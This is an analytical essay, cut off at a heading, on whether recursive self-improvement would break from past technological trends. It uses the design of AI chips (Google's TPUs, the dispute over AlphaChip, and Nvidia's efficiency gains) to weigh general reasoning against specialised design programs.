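# Is recursive self-improvement a special kind of technological progress? General reasoning and the design of AI chips

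## What does it mean to say that recursive self-improvement is special?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves what determines its own ability, such as its code, its training and the chips it runs on, and the improved system then makes the next improvement. Many people expect this process to change technology more abruptly than earlier tools did. The main objection is that specialised programs already help to design AI chips, and progress has stayed on trend.

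AI chip design illustrates the disagreement. Suppose Google engineers ask a language model to improve itself. The model runs on TPUs (tensor processing units), chips that Google builds for neural network arithmetic and uses to train and run its AI models. The model concludes that the chip is the bottleneck, so it designs a new TPU rather than looking for errors in its training data or slow stretches of code. Google has a factory make the chip, trains the next model on it, and asks that model to improve itself too.

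Google already describes some of its work in nearly these terms. *Ben Livengood's Shortform* quotes an account of a circuit that an AI system proposed for an upcoming TPU: "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". Livengood asks, half seriously, whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and a TPU devotes much of its circuitry to that operation. According to slides from Stanford, the chip's peak speed rose from 46 trillion operations a second in the second version to 2,300 trillion in the seventh, in the same 16-bit number format. Memory per chip rose from 16 to 192 gigabytes. Google also links chips into a single machine called a pod, which grew from 256 chips to 9,216 between the same two versions. A whole pod's peak speed therefore rose about 1,800-fold, though real workloads reach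 only part of any peak.

A developer can use a gain like that to pay less for the same model, or to train a larger model, use more training data or run more experiments. The second use matters a good deal. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, said in the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* (2020) that increasing amounts of computation were visibly driving AI progress.

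But a new TPU does not change what the existing model has learned. It lets that model run faster or in more copies, and the model's successor benefits more. Whether this is *self*-improvement depends on the definition. The post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes an "easy" sense, in which AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs, from a "hard" sense, in which an AI rewrites itself and keeps its memories and goals. Redesigning the TPU fits only the easy sense. An older post, from 2008, quoted in Daily AI News' *Lossy self-improvement*, uses a still narrower definition, in which recursion happens when someone gives an AI the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". Redesigning a chip does not meet that definition, because a chip is not a cognitive algorithm. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude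 models, reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that no such system exists yet.

The broad definition at the start of this section includes chips, but it still excludes a lot. If Google used a better TPU only to serve videos more cheaply, the gain would not improve chip design. A good test, from Turing Post, is whether the gains make the next round of research more effective. The Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, makes the same distinction in its entry on the term. A system's gains can compound if it also gets better at improving itself, but otherwise each gain is only added to the last.

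### The argument

Techstrong's *Beyond Superintelligence* (2026) credits the first statement of the idea to the British mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than any person could, and those machines could design still better ones. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

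Good's argument skips a step. A machine that can design a better machine leads to an intelligence explosion only if its ability to find improvements grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding them. Good also starts with an ultraintelligent machine that has already been built, so he doesn't address how suddenly that machine would arrive.

The idea is appealing because recursive self-improvement contrasts with the way people have made progress so far. Human beings pass on knowledge and tools, but they still think with the brains they had fifty thousand years ago, as the Alignment Forum entry notes. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes a similar observation (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities). Intelligence improves many things, but so far it has done little to improve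 the human brain, its main source.

The modern version of the intuition adds a claim about generality, which requires two more terms. A specialised optimiser is a program that searches for the best solution to one fixed problem with a fixed measure of success. For example, a program given the blocks of a circuit and a rule for scoring layouts will rearrange the blocks until the score stops rising, but it will never propose a circuit with fewer blocks, or a change to the neural network that would make half the circuit unnecessary. Shah's example of a narrow system, in the Future of Life Institute podcast, was Google Maps, which is good at the job its designers gave it but cannot transfer its knowledge to a new one. A general reasoner is a system that can choose which problem to work on, restate it, and draw on knowledge from any field to solve it.

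The boundary depends on the task as well as the system. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* sets apart "closed loop" tasks, such as tuning low-level code, where a program can check at once whether a change helped and needs no broad understanding. When a general model does such a task, it is doing a specialised optimiser's job. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI system and asks them to make it run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup; by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. People had fixed the goal and the scoring in advance. Anthropic still found a large gap between its models and its staff in choosing goals, which the model in the TPU story would have to do.

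With those terms in hand, the intuition looks like this:

1. A general reasoner can search for improvements more widely than specialised optimisers can, because nobody has to fix the problem for it beforehand.
2. Some of the improvements it finds, such as a better TPU, make the reasoner better at finding further improvements.
3. So progress in AI will break from its past trend.

Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, gave a good informal defence of the feedback step in an interview with Katja Grace of AI Impacts (Filan 2021, *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*). He compared AI with bread. Better bread makes people healthier, healthier people have more ideas, and a few of those ideas are about bread. This feedback loop is very indirect, whereas making AI smarter seems to affect AI research far more directly. Filan then admitted that the argument was less compelling out loud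 than it had been in his head.

### The objection

Grace agreed that a tighter loop should go faster, other things equal. But tight loops are not new. Programmers write software that immediately helps them to write better software, and in Grace's view the world is already in an intelligence explosion, only a slow one. Applied to chips, the reply runs as follows:

1. Specialised programs already optimise the hardware that AI runs on.
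2. Better hardware runs those programs faster, so some of the gain already feeds back.
3. No break in the trend followed.
4. So feedback into AI's own hardware is not enough to produce a break.

Google has used one such program, AlphaChip, on four generations of TPUs, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*. AlphaChip joined a much older loop. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* notes that chip designers have long relied on software that needs a lot of computing power, and that each generation of chips runs this software more efficiently, but the rate of improvement has not run away. The same essay shows how a loop can die out, with an example in which an efficiency gain saves $300,000 a year but the research behind it takes over 16 years to pay for itself, so the gain cannot fund the next one.

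AI Impacts argues more generally that positive feedback loops are common, but very few of them move fast enough and far enough to dominate anything. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement to be different needs a reason beyond the fact that it is a feedback loop.

The objection is strong against an argument based on feedback alone, but much weaker against the claim about generality. Once a program that places circuit blocks produces nearly optimal layouts, it gains little from a faster chip because it can't work on anything else. A general reasoner could move on to the memory system, the number format or the neural network itself. So a defender of the intuition can accept every fact about existing tools and answer that their feedback loops stall because each tool works on only a narrow range of problems.

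The fact that no break followed also doesn't show, by itself, that the feedback was weak. It may have been strong but offset by the rising difficulty of improving chips. The trend in chip performance already includes decades of help from design software, and without that help progress might have slowed as the easy improvements ran out. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that once AI automates AI research, feedback could accelerate progress rather than only sustain it.

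### Wider search, acceleration and suddenness

The claim that progress will break from its trend combines three questions that can have different answers: whether general reasoning finds more than narrow search does, whether feeding the gains back makes progress accelerate, and whether the change would be sudden. A general reasoner might find one superb chip design that no narrow program would have reached, and then nothing more of significance, so progress would jump but not accelerate afterward. Or it might find only what existing tools would have found, but finish each round faster than the last, so progress would accelerate.

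AI Impacts measures sudden progress by looking for discontinuities. It defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend, and measures its size by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. In its computer chess example, the ratings of the best programs jumped in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of progress. Extending the past trend requires judgement, but large discontinuities are rare however one reasonably extends it.

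The table gives the month in which each of three imaginary histories of chip performance reaches a given level. In the steady history, performance doubles every 24 months. In the accelerating history, the first doubling takes 24 months and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. In the history with a jump, performance doubles every 24 months, except that a new chip in month 48 is 32 times as fast as its predecessor.

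| Performance (start = 1) | Steady | Accelerating | One jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 | 48 | 42 | 48 |
| 16 | 96 | 66 | 48 |
| 128 | 168 | 83 | 48 |
| 256 | 192 | 86 | 72 |
| 512 | 216 | 89 | 96 |

A 32-fold gain is five doublings, so the jump is worth ten years of past progress. Suppose that the accelerating history consists of small redesigns, each 5% faster than the last. At the original pace a 5% gain takes about 1.7 months, so no single advance in that history is ever worth as much as two months of past progress. By AI Impacts' definition it contains no discontinuity at all. It still overtakes the history with the jump before month 89, and if nothing got in the way it would fit any number of doublings into its first eight years. (Something would get in the way. Factories alone need time to make each new chip.)

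Shah made the same distinction in the Future of Life Institute podcast with simpler numbers. On a continuous path, AI improves by one unit in a year, then two, then three, then five, rather than jumping from two units a year to twenty or a hundred. Shah preferred "continuous" to the more usual "slow" because a continuous path may still take very little time.

How smooth a path looks also depends on how often someone measures it. Someone who measured the accelerating history only once a year would see performance rise more than fivefold during the seventh year. That is nearly five years of progress at the original rate, and about the size of the chess jump. AI Impacts concedes that a feedback loop, though not strictly a discontinuity, would be much like one for the people living through it if growth became fast enough quickly enough.

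Researchers disagree on each of these questions separately. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, expects both acceleration and abruptness. The Alignment Forum quotes the view that a self-improving AI "should either flatline or blow up", since only a very exact rate of diminishing returns would give anything in between. The economist Robin Hanson expects a slow accumulation of improvements with no sharp change. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman combines elements of both views, which the usual labels hide. He thinks that broadly human-level AI would bring an intelligence explosion in less than a year, but he also reads the record of hardware as quite continuous and that of software as free of drastic jumps. Adam Gleave took a similar but milder position in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), where he considered very fast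 exponential growth plausible and a discontinuity extremely unlikely.

Grace told Filan that it helps to consider separately the periods before and after AI can contribute much to AI research. Growth in the later period might be unlike anything in the history of technology. But for an explosion to happen suddenly, AI's usefulness to AI research would have to go from poor to very good in one step. In the TPU case, much therefore depends on what the previous model could do. If it could already design a slightly worse chip, the new design is one more step in progress that was already accelerating.

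## How much of chip design do specialised programs already do?

Specialised programs have done most of the detailed work in chip design for decades. Engineers decide what the chip is for and how to measure its quality, and programs work out where to put millions of components and the wires between them.

### From architecture to tape-out

Engineers start with the architecture, which sets what circuits the chip will contain, which number formats it will use and how data will move around it. For a TPU, they choose how many multipliers to build and how much memory to put beside them. Simulators estimate how fast each candidate design would run a given neural network, but people pick the candidates. They also have to guess what future neural networks will look like. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) note in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that chips take years to design,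 so a team must aim at the networks of two to five years ahead.

Engineers then describe the circuit in a hardware description language such as Verilog. The code looks like an ordinary program, but it specifies what the circuits do on each tick of the chip's clock. One line might add two 16-bit numbers on every tick and store the result. Engineers have traditionally written this code themselves and used software to simulate it and catch mistakes.

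In the next step, logic synthesis, a program translates the code into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them. For the addition above, it can use a small adder, in which each digit waits for the carry from the digit before, or a larger, faster one that works out the carries in advance. Engineers set the clock speed, and the program looks for the smallest circuit that can run at that speed. It makes choices like this throughout the chip without anyone reviewing each one.

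The circuit then needs a physical layout. A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as a memory subsystem or a compute unit, as Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains. Each block contains macros, which are large ready-made pieces, usually memories, and standard cells, which are tiny groups of gates. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) tests layout programs on a four-core processor called BlackParrot. One version of the processor has 220 macros and about 700,000 standard cells.

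Floorplanning means deciding where the large pieces go. Engineers have long done it partly by hand, moving macros around and rerunning their software for weeks, because one badly placed memory can force thousands of wires to take longer routes. Programs then do nearly all of the placement and routing. They position the standard cells, lay out the power supply and the clock signal, and run the wires through the chip's layers of metal. If the resulting design is too slow, engineers change the floorplan or the code.

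Verification runs alongside all of this. Simulators run the design on test cases, other programs prove that the netlist still matches the code, and others check the layout against the factory's geometric rules. Engineers have to decide what the chip is supposed to do and which situations to test, since a program can't determine their intentions from the code. When the checks pass, the team sends the design to the factory, a step called tape-out. A serious error found later can mean making the chip again.

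### Sixty years of design programs

Computers have helped lay out circuits since the 1960s. Mirhoseini and colleagues describe how the methods changed as circuits grew. The early programs cut a circuit into smaller and smaller parts and arranged each part separately. This was fast, but a poor early cut could ruin the whole layout.

In the 1980s many designers switched to simulated annealing, a method named after the slow cooling of metal. The program starts with a layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that improves the layout and some that make it worse, though fewer of these over time, so that it doesn't get stuck with the first decent arrangement it finds. Annealing gives good layouts but becomes slow on large circuits. From the 1990s, analytic methods took over. They turn the layout into a smooth mathematical problem and move many components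 at once. A group at the University of California, San Diego, published one of these methods, RePlAce, in 2019. It treats the components as electric charges that push each other apart.

Logic synthesis brought a similar change. When it spread in the late 1980s, engineers stopped choosing most gates by hand. So the feedback loop described in the objection is already several decades old.

Machine learning has arrived mostly as an extra layer on top of the older tools. Synopsys and Cadence, the two largest suppliers of chip design software, sell DSO.ai and Cerebrus, which run the existing design programs again and again and learn which settings give lower power or a faster clock. Both are specialised optimisers. (The suppliers have since moved toward general models as well: *Between Spark and Silicon* lists AI agents for design and verification that Cadence and Siemens announced in February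 2026.)

### How AlphaChip places blocks

AlphaChip, the Google program from the previous section, works differently. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries things, receives a score and adjusts itself to score better. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares its task to a board game, and the 2020 paper describes the moves:

1. AlphaChip represents the block as a graph, with a node for each component and links for the wires. A separate program first groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters.
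2. It divides the surface of the block into a grid, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average.
3. It places the macros one at a time, largest first. At each turn the network receives a summary of the graph, the macro it has to place and a map of the squares with enough room. It gives each of those squares a probability, and AlphaChip picks one.
4. Once all the macros are down, an older method treats the wires as springs and lets them pull the clusters into position.
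5. AlphaChip scores the finished layout and adjusts the network so that the choices behind good scores become more likely.

The score has to be quick to calculate. A full evaluation with commercial software takes hours, sometimes more than a day, and the network needs hundreds of thousands of layouts to learn from. AlphaChip therefore uses a stand-in called the proxy cost. In the version that Cheng and colleagues tested on Google's public example, it is

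cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

where a lower cost is better. Density measures how tightly the components are packed, and congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space. (The 2020 version used density as a fixed limit instead.) To estimate the length of a connection, the program draws the smallest rectangle around the points it joins and adds the rectangle's width to its height. If the points are at (1, 1), (4, 3) and (2, 6), the estimate is 3 + 5 = 8. All three terms are scaled so that they can be added.

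On Google's public example, a small processor called Ariane, AlphaChip scored 0.092 for wire length, 0.509 for density and 0.829 for congestion, giving a combined score of 0.761, where lower is better. A human expert's layout scored 1.126, but the human wasn't trying to minimise this formula. After a commercial program had placed the standard cells, AlphaChip's layout had an estimated wire length of 0.94 metres, no better than the human's 0.93.

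AlphaChip also trains on old designs before it starts on a new one, which is called pre-training. In the main experiments, it pre-trained on 20 blocks for 48 hours. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report in *That Chip Has Sailed* that on Ariane, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the result a pre-trained one produced in six. So AlphaChip carries knowledge from one chip to the next, unlike annealing. It is still a specialised optimiser, because all the macros and connections are fixed before it starts placing anything.

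### What Google reports

Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, which Google sent for manufacture in August 2020. They count 15 in the v5p, which followed a year later, and 25 in Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, which followed in October 2022. Google also used seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor for its data centres. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaChip's layouts had shorter wires than the TPU design team's, and AlphaChip supplied more of the floorplan with each generation.

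These counts of blocks don't measure how much faster the chips became, and there are only scattered figures on that. CHIPS Alliance's *How Google is Applying Machine Learning to Macro Placement* (2021) summarises a talk about the TPU v4 by Young-Joon Lee, a Google engineer. AlphaChip finished the placement within 24 hours, about 40 to 55 times faster than an engineer, who needed six to eight weeks. The layout was only slightly different in quality, with wires 3% shorter and 23 more violations of the factory's design rules.

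The best-known claims come from *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021). The paper reported that AlphaChip produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts. On the five blocks in the main comparison, AlphaChip's layouts used between 12% less and 2% more power than the manual ones, and in all five the slowest signal path missed its deadline by less than in the manual layout.

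### The dispute over AlphaChip

Other chip design researchers soon doubted that AlphaChip was better than older programs. A second team at Google wrote a paper arguing that simulated annealing, properly set up, beat AlphaChip. Google declined to publish it, and Goldie and colleagues quote an internal committee's finding that the experiments did not support the paper's conclusions. Google also dismissed a researcher who had challenged the work. The researcher sued, and they settled in 2024.

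In 2023 Cheng and colleagues at San Diego published the first outside test. Google had released only part of its code, so they rebuilt the missing pieces and compared AlphaChip with annealing, human experts and commercial software. Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine, quotes their conclusion that the human and annealing layouts were better in most cases.

Igor Markov, in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), combined the evidence from both groups and added objections to the method. Annealing can move a macro again if it turns out to be in the way, whereas AlphaChip can't move one it has placed until it starts a new layout. The grid rules out many good positions. The proxy cost leaves out timing, although the *Nature* paper claimed better timing. Markov argued that Google might use an inferior program anyway, because companies often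 use their own tools to test them, and because a mediocre layout does little harm in the many blocks that don't limit a chip's speed.

Goldie and colleagues called that explanation absurd, because TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project and the TPU team accepted AlphaChip's layouts only after a long effort to win its trust. They objected mainly that the 2023 test skipped pre-training, which removed the method's chief advantage. The test also used 26 processes to collect training experience instead of 512, stopped some training runs too early and relied on older manufacturing technologies. They cited a May 2020 comparison on 20 TPU blocks, in which Google's engineers ranked layouts without knowing their source. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. *Nature* also investigated the 2021 paper, and in 2024 it published an addendum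 and let the paper stand.

Nearly everyone involved has an interest in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov works for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he did not disclose having co-written the unpublished Google paper. By 2026 *Communications of the ACM* had announced, in a notice attached to Markov's article, that it was investigating the article's content and disclosures. Goldie and Mirhoseini now run Ricursive Intelligence, a company built on AI chip design. The San Diego group includes developers of RePlAce, one of the programs that Goldie and colleagues claimed AlphaChip beat.

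The most useful evidence is the San Diego group's second test, which a journal accepted in December 2025. This time they started from the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024, used 256 collection processes, doubled the recommended training and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. On Ariane, their AlphaChip runs scored better than Google's own published run, so they probably weren't misusing the program. The table shows their results for BlackParrot in an older 45-nanometre technology. The delay column shows how far the slowest signal path exceeded its target of 1,300 picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

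| Layout by | Wire length (m) | Power (mW) | Delay (ps) | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, no practice | 47.8 | 4,822 | 205 | 56.8 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 | 4,569 | 230 | 64.0 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 4,512 | 230 | 11.2 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 | 4,485 | 191 | 0.3 |
| Cadence's program | 23.1 | 4,429 | 144 | 0.3 |
| Human expert | 25.9 | 4,470 | 97 | under 12 |

Pre-training clearly helped, as Google had said it would, but the pre-trained AlphaChip still had longer wires than all four rivals on the 7-nanometre version of BlackParrot. Annealing reached the lowest proxy cost in six of nine combinations of design and technology, even though AlphaChip was trained to minimise that cost. AlphaChip often did better than annealing on timing. For the BlackParrot layout in the table, it needed 21,507 processor-hours, against 2.6 for Cadence's program.

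Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the proxy cost predicts the quality of the finished chip. They ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane by proxy cost and compared this with their ranking on the final measurements. In a random pair of these layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost also has lower power about 66% of the time, but it has better worst-case timing only about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Goldie and colleagues had answered an earlier version of this criticism by noting that proxy goals in machine learning are often only weakly correlated with the real goal. That is fair, but developers can usually check a finished language model quickly, while each check of a chip layout takes hours.

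The public evidence is against the claim that AlphaChip beats the best older programs. It doesn't rule out that AlphaChip works well on TPU blocks, where it can train on blocks very similar to the one it has to place. Nobody outside Google can test this, because the TPU designs are secret. Patrick Madden, a placement researcher, told *Communications of the ACM* that Google could settle the matter by running the standard public tests itself. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside study that had reproduced the *Nature* results.

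Most of the industry has not followed Google's lead, though some companies have, such as the chip company MediaTek, which extended AlphaChip for its own designs. Thomas Andersen, a vice president at Synopsys, said in 2026 that attempts to improve the core design algorithms with reinforcement learning had not "really panned out". Research continues. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the score from experts' layouts instead of writing a formula for it, on the grounds that wire length is only one of many things that make a layout good.

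The dispute between Google and its critics matters little to the question of recursive self-improvement, because both sides describe specialised programs doing part of the floorplanning. Google says a program that learns from experience now does this work, while the critics say ordinary specialised programs were already doing it better, and in minutes.

### How much a better layout is worth

The BlackParrot results also show how much floorplanning can change a chip. The best layout in the table has half the total wire length of the worst but uses only 8% less power. The gates and memories, which presumably use most of the power, are much the same in every layout. Timing varies a little more than power. If the slowest path limits the clock speed, the human expert's layout could run about 10% faster than the pre-trained AlphaChip's.

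These are differences between good and bad layouts. A chip company already has good layouts, so it has less room for improvement. On BlackParrot, the layout from Cadence's program used 1% less power than the human expert's. On MemPool Group, the largest of the public designs, it used 1% to 3% less.

When the *Nature* paper came out, an engineer who had worked on physical design and processor verification compared floorplanning to deciding where to put the buildings in a city. If the library moves next door to the city hall, the mayor spends less time walking, but the meetings take as long as before. Chips also often do other work while they wait for data, much as the mayor might read letters on the way. The engineer expected performance to improve by less than 1%, which looks too low for a chip with a poor layout but reasonable for one that experts have already worked on.

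Gains from layout also run out. Suppose a new program makes a chip 10% faster, its successor adds 5%, and each later program adds half as much as the one before. Together they would make the chip about 21% faster, however many programs followed. If chip performance doubles every two years, a 21% gain is less than seven months of ordinary progress.

Saving engineers' time may matter more than improving the layout. If a floorplan takes a day instead of six weeks, the team can see the physical consequences of an architectural change while there is still time to reconsider it. But verification and manufacturing take as long as before, so the chip may not reach the data centre much sooner.

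The programs are useful, but the trend in TPU performance showed no visible break after Google adopted AlphaChip, which partly supports the objection. However, the feedback in this case was very weak. Cadence's program placed BlackParrot in 20 minutes, so a chip twice as fast would save ten minutes in a project that lasts years. AlphaChip also had no influence over the number format, the number of multipliers or the size of the memory, which engineers had settled before it placed any macros.

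## What could general reasoning find that specialised programs cannot?

The decisions that engineers make before AlphaChip starts can change a chip far more than its layout can. A general reasoner can change those decisions, which a specialised optimiser has to take as given. This is the best reason to think that general reasoning differs in kind from specialised search.

A general reasoner designing a TPU could use fewer bits for the numbers the chip multiplies, retrain the neural network to work with these shorter numbers, and rewrite the compiler, which turns the network into instructions for the chip. It could also conclude that the network wastes computation and the chip doesn't need to change.

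### Shorter wires or shorter numbers

A placement program can reduce the area and power that a chip's multipliers use by moving them closer together and shortening the wires between them, but every multiplier keeps all its gates. An engineer who asks whether the neural network needs such long numbers may be able to remove most of the gates by using shorter ones.

Multipliers work much like long multiplication, which multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Multiplying two 8-digit binary numbers takes 64 small products, while multiplying two 4-digit numbers takes 16. Halving the length of the numbers therefore shrinks the multiplier to about a quarter of its size.

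Real circuits come close to this. Bill Dally is the chief scientist of Nvidia, whose graphics processors (GPUs) are the main alternative to TPUs. His *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) gives figures for multipliers in an older 45-nanometre technology. A multiplier for 32-bit floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation, takes up 7,700 square micrometres and uses 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per multiplication. The 16-bit version takes up 1,640 square micrometres, or 21% as much, and uses 1.1 picojoules.

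The rest of the chip gains less, because halving the number of bits only halves the energy used by wires and memories. In one experimental Nvidia chip, arithmetic used 47% of the energy, and storing and moving data used most of the rest. Halving the length of all the numbers in a chip with that split would cut its energy use to roughly 0.47/4 + 0.53/2 = 0.38 of the original, so the chip could do about 2.6 times as much work with the same power. For comparison, the best BlackParrot layout in the San Diego test used 8% less power than the worst.

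But shorter numbers can ruin a neural network, and a placement program cannot check whether they will. Four bits can represent only 16 different values. Dally (2026), in the lecture *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, describes a network whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, run from −0.8 to 0.8 but mostly lie near zero. If the 16 values were spaced evenly across that range, most would fall where there are few weights. It works better to set any weight beyond ±0.2 to ±0.2 and use all 16 values within that smaller range. This makes the few large weights less accurate but the many small ones more accurate. With a well-chosen cut-off, four bits are almost as good as six.

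Nvidia's engineers also gave each group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor. This adds half a bit of storage per number and gains about one bit of precision. Finding improvements like these requires knowledge of circuits, statistics and neural networks together, and a program that starts from a finished circuit can't find any of them.

A wider search also takes more work. Ten options for each of five features make 100,000 combinations, and properly testing one may involve training a network and designing a circuit. A general reasoner has an advantage only if it can tell which few combinations are worth testing.

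### Changing the model and the chip together

Some changes help only when two things change at once. The numbers in this invented example are the speeds of each model on each chip, with answer quality held equal.

| | Today's chip | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| Today's model | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| New model | 0.7 | 3.0 |

A chip team that takes today's model as given will reject the new chip, and a model team that has to use today's chip will reject the new model. Both teams solve their own problem correctly, but together they miss a threefold gain. Two specialised optimisers, one for the chip and one for the model, would miss it too.

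This happens to some extent in real AI research. After Dally's lecture, an audience member pointed out that the available GPUs limit which algorithms researchers come up with. Dally, who works for Nvidia, which sells the GPUs, thought this was a good thing.

Nvidia itself has sometimes changed both the chip and the network. In 2015, Dally and a colleague reported that developers can set many of a trained network's weights to zero without losing accuracy. Multiplying by zero wastes energy, but the zeros fell in irregular places and chips work best on regular patterns, so Dally spent the next four or five years looking for a practical design that would skip them. In the design that worked, developers keep at most two of every four weights, set the others to zero and retrain the network so that the remaining weights make up for the loss. The chip then skips the zeros, which doubles its peak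 speed.

Google may be planning to go much further. In July 2026 the news site The Information reported that Google was developing a chip for its Gemini models, informally called Frozen v2. *Google Frozen chip* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the circuits would follow the structure of Gemini's neural network. Google could still load new weights but could not change the structure. An earlier version would have fixed the weights too, according to *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture* (James, 2026). Google had not confirmed the project and was reportedly still deciding how much of the model to build into the chip.

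Frozen v2 would reportedly produce 6 to 10 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per unit of power as Google's latest TPUs. SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly developing ‘Frozen v2’ AI chip optimized for Gemini models* (2026) attributes this to fewer calculations and less movement of data. Moving less data could matter a great deal, because in Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number takes 640 picojoules from a separate memory chip but 5 from a small memory on the same chip. SiliconANGLE's own guess is that Google might fit all of Gemini into memory on the chip.

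Google does not expect to use Frozen v2 before 2028, though, and ordinary chips will improve in the meantime. According to *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), the energy efficiency of Nvidia's chips improved 1,250-fold in 12 years, or about 3.3-fold every two years. If TPUs improve at that rate, Frozen v2 would be only about two or three times as efficient as the ordinary TPUs of 2028.

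Fixing the model's structure in the chip also risks shutting out later improvements. In his lecture, given before the Frozen v2 report, Dally argued that building a particular attention algorithm into a chip "doesn't buy you anything". (Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones.) His example was DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with a new form of attention, which a chip built too tightly around the old form could not have exploited. Dally has an interest in this argument, since Nvidia sells programmable chips, and Google's engineers evidently expect a large gain from specialising. Even so, a company that designs both the model and the chip can make sure they match when the chip arrives only by giving up any better structure its researchers discover in the meantime.

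### How much progress came from restating the problem

Nvidia's record gives a rough idea of how much these wider changes improve performance. Its K20X chip, from 2012, could perform about 4 trillion operations a second. The H100 reached 4,000 trillion about a decade later, and the B200 reached 20,000 trillion in 2024. Dally divides the gain into factors that multiply together. The last two columns convert these factors into doublings, which are easier to compare.

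| Source of the gain | To the H100 | To the B200 | Doublings to the B200 | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 | 32 | 5.0 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 | 3.6 | 30% |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 | 1.6 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 8% |
| Two pieces of silicon in one GPU | none | 2 | 1.0 | 8% |
| Total | 1,000 | 4,800 | 12.2 | 100% |

Complex instructions save energy because a GPU spends about 30 picojoules fetching and decoding each instruction and collecting the numbers for it. A simple instruction does one multiplication and one addition, which take only 1.5 picojoules, so about 95% of the energy is overhead. In 2017 Nvidia added an instruction that multiplies two four-by-four grids of numbers and adds the result to a third. Its 128 operations take 110 picojoules, which reduces the overhead to about a fifth of the total.

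The list doesn't include layout. Shorter numbers, complex instructions and skipped zeros all changed what the chip had to do, and together they account for 79% of the doublings. A stricter estimate would leave out the instructions, since a program could search for better ones without changing the neural network. Shorter numbers and skipped zeros, which depend on what the network can tolerate, account for about half of the doublings.

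Even the stricter estimate depends on how one divides the credit. The Next Platform, a computing news site, splits the thousandfold gain to the H100 differently, with a factor of only 4 for shorter numbers and 100 for the rest of the architecture. It probably counts the length of the numbers, which shrinks fourfold from 32 bits to 8, while the other split counts the size of the multipliers, which shrinks about sixteenfold. With a factor of 4, shorter numbers and skipped zeros would account for only three of the ten doublings. Better manufacturing stays at 13% in both splits.

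These are also peak speeds, in which an operation on 4-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers. Real speeds have often risen less. When a language model writes text for a single user, the chip has to read from memory every weight the model uses for each token, so halving the number of bits in each weight at best doubles the speed.

Part of the gain also came from a correction that Nvidia could make only once. Dally explains that the company designed its 2012 chip for graphics and scientific computing, which need long numbers. The chip suited neural networks poorly, so engineers could improve it quickly by adapting it to them. The step from 8 bits to 4 added only a factor of two to Dally's total, after a factor of sixteen from the two previous halvings. Dally still expects "a bunch of doublings" from further changes, including formats well below four bits, but he accepts that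 the easy ones are gone. Searches for better number formats therefore run into diminishing returns, as searches for better layouts do. A general reasoner can then switch to another kind of improvement, but this helps only if there is a good one to find.

General reasoning could also improve the neural network that runs on the chip. In 2014 a network called GoogLeNet recognised images better than a leading rival, VGG, with roughly a tenth of the operations. By Dally's figures, Nvidia needed more than three years of chip improvements for a tenfold gain. Six months after the H100's first results in a standard speed test, Nvidia's programmers had used better software to make the same chip two and a half to three times as fast. In his 2024 slides, Dally expected a further tenfold gain in efficiency from hardware, but a tenfold to hundredfold gain from better and more specialised models, which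 a system that worked only on the chip would miss.

### Engineers already reason generally

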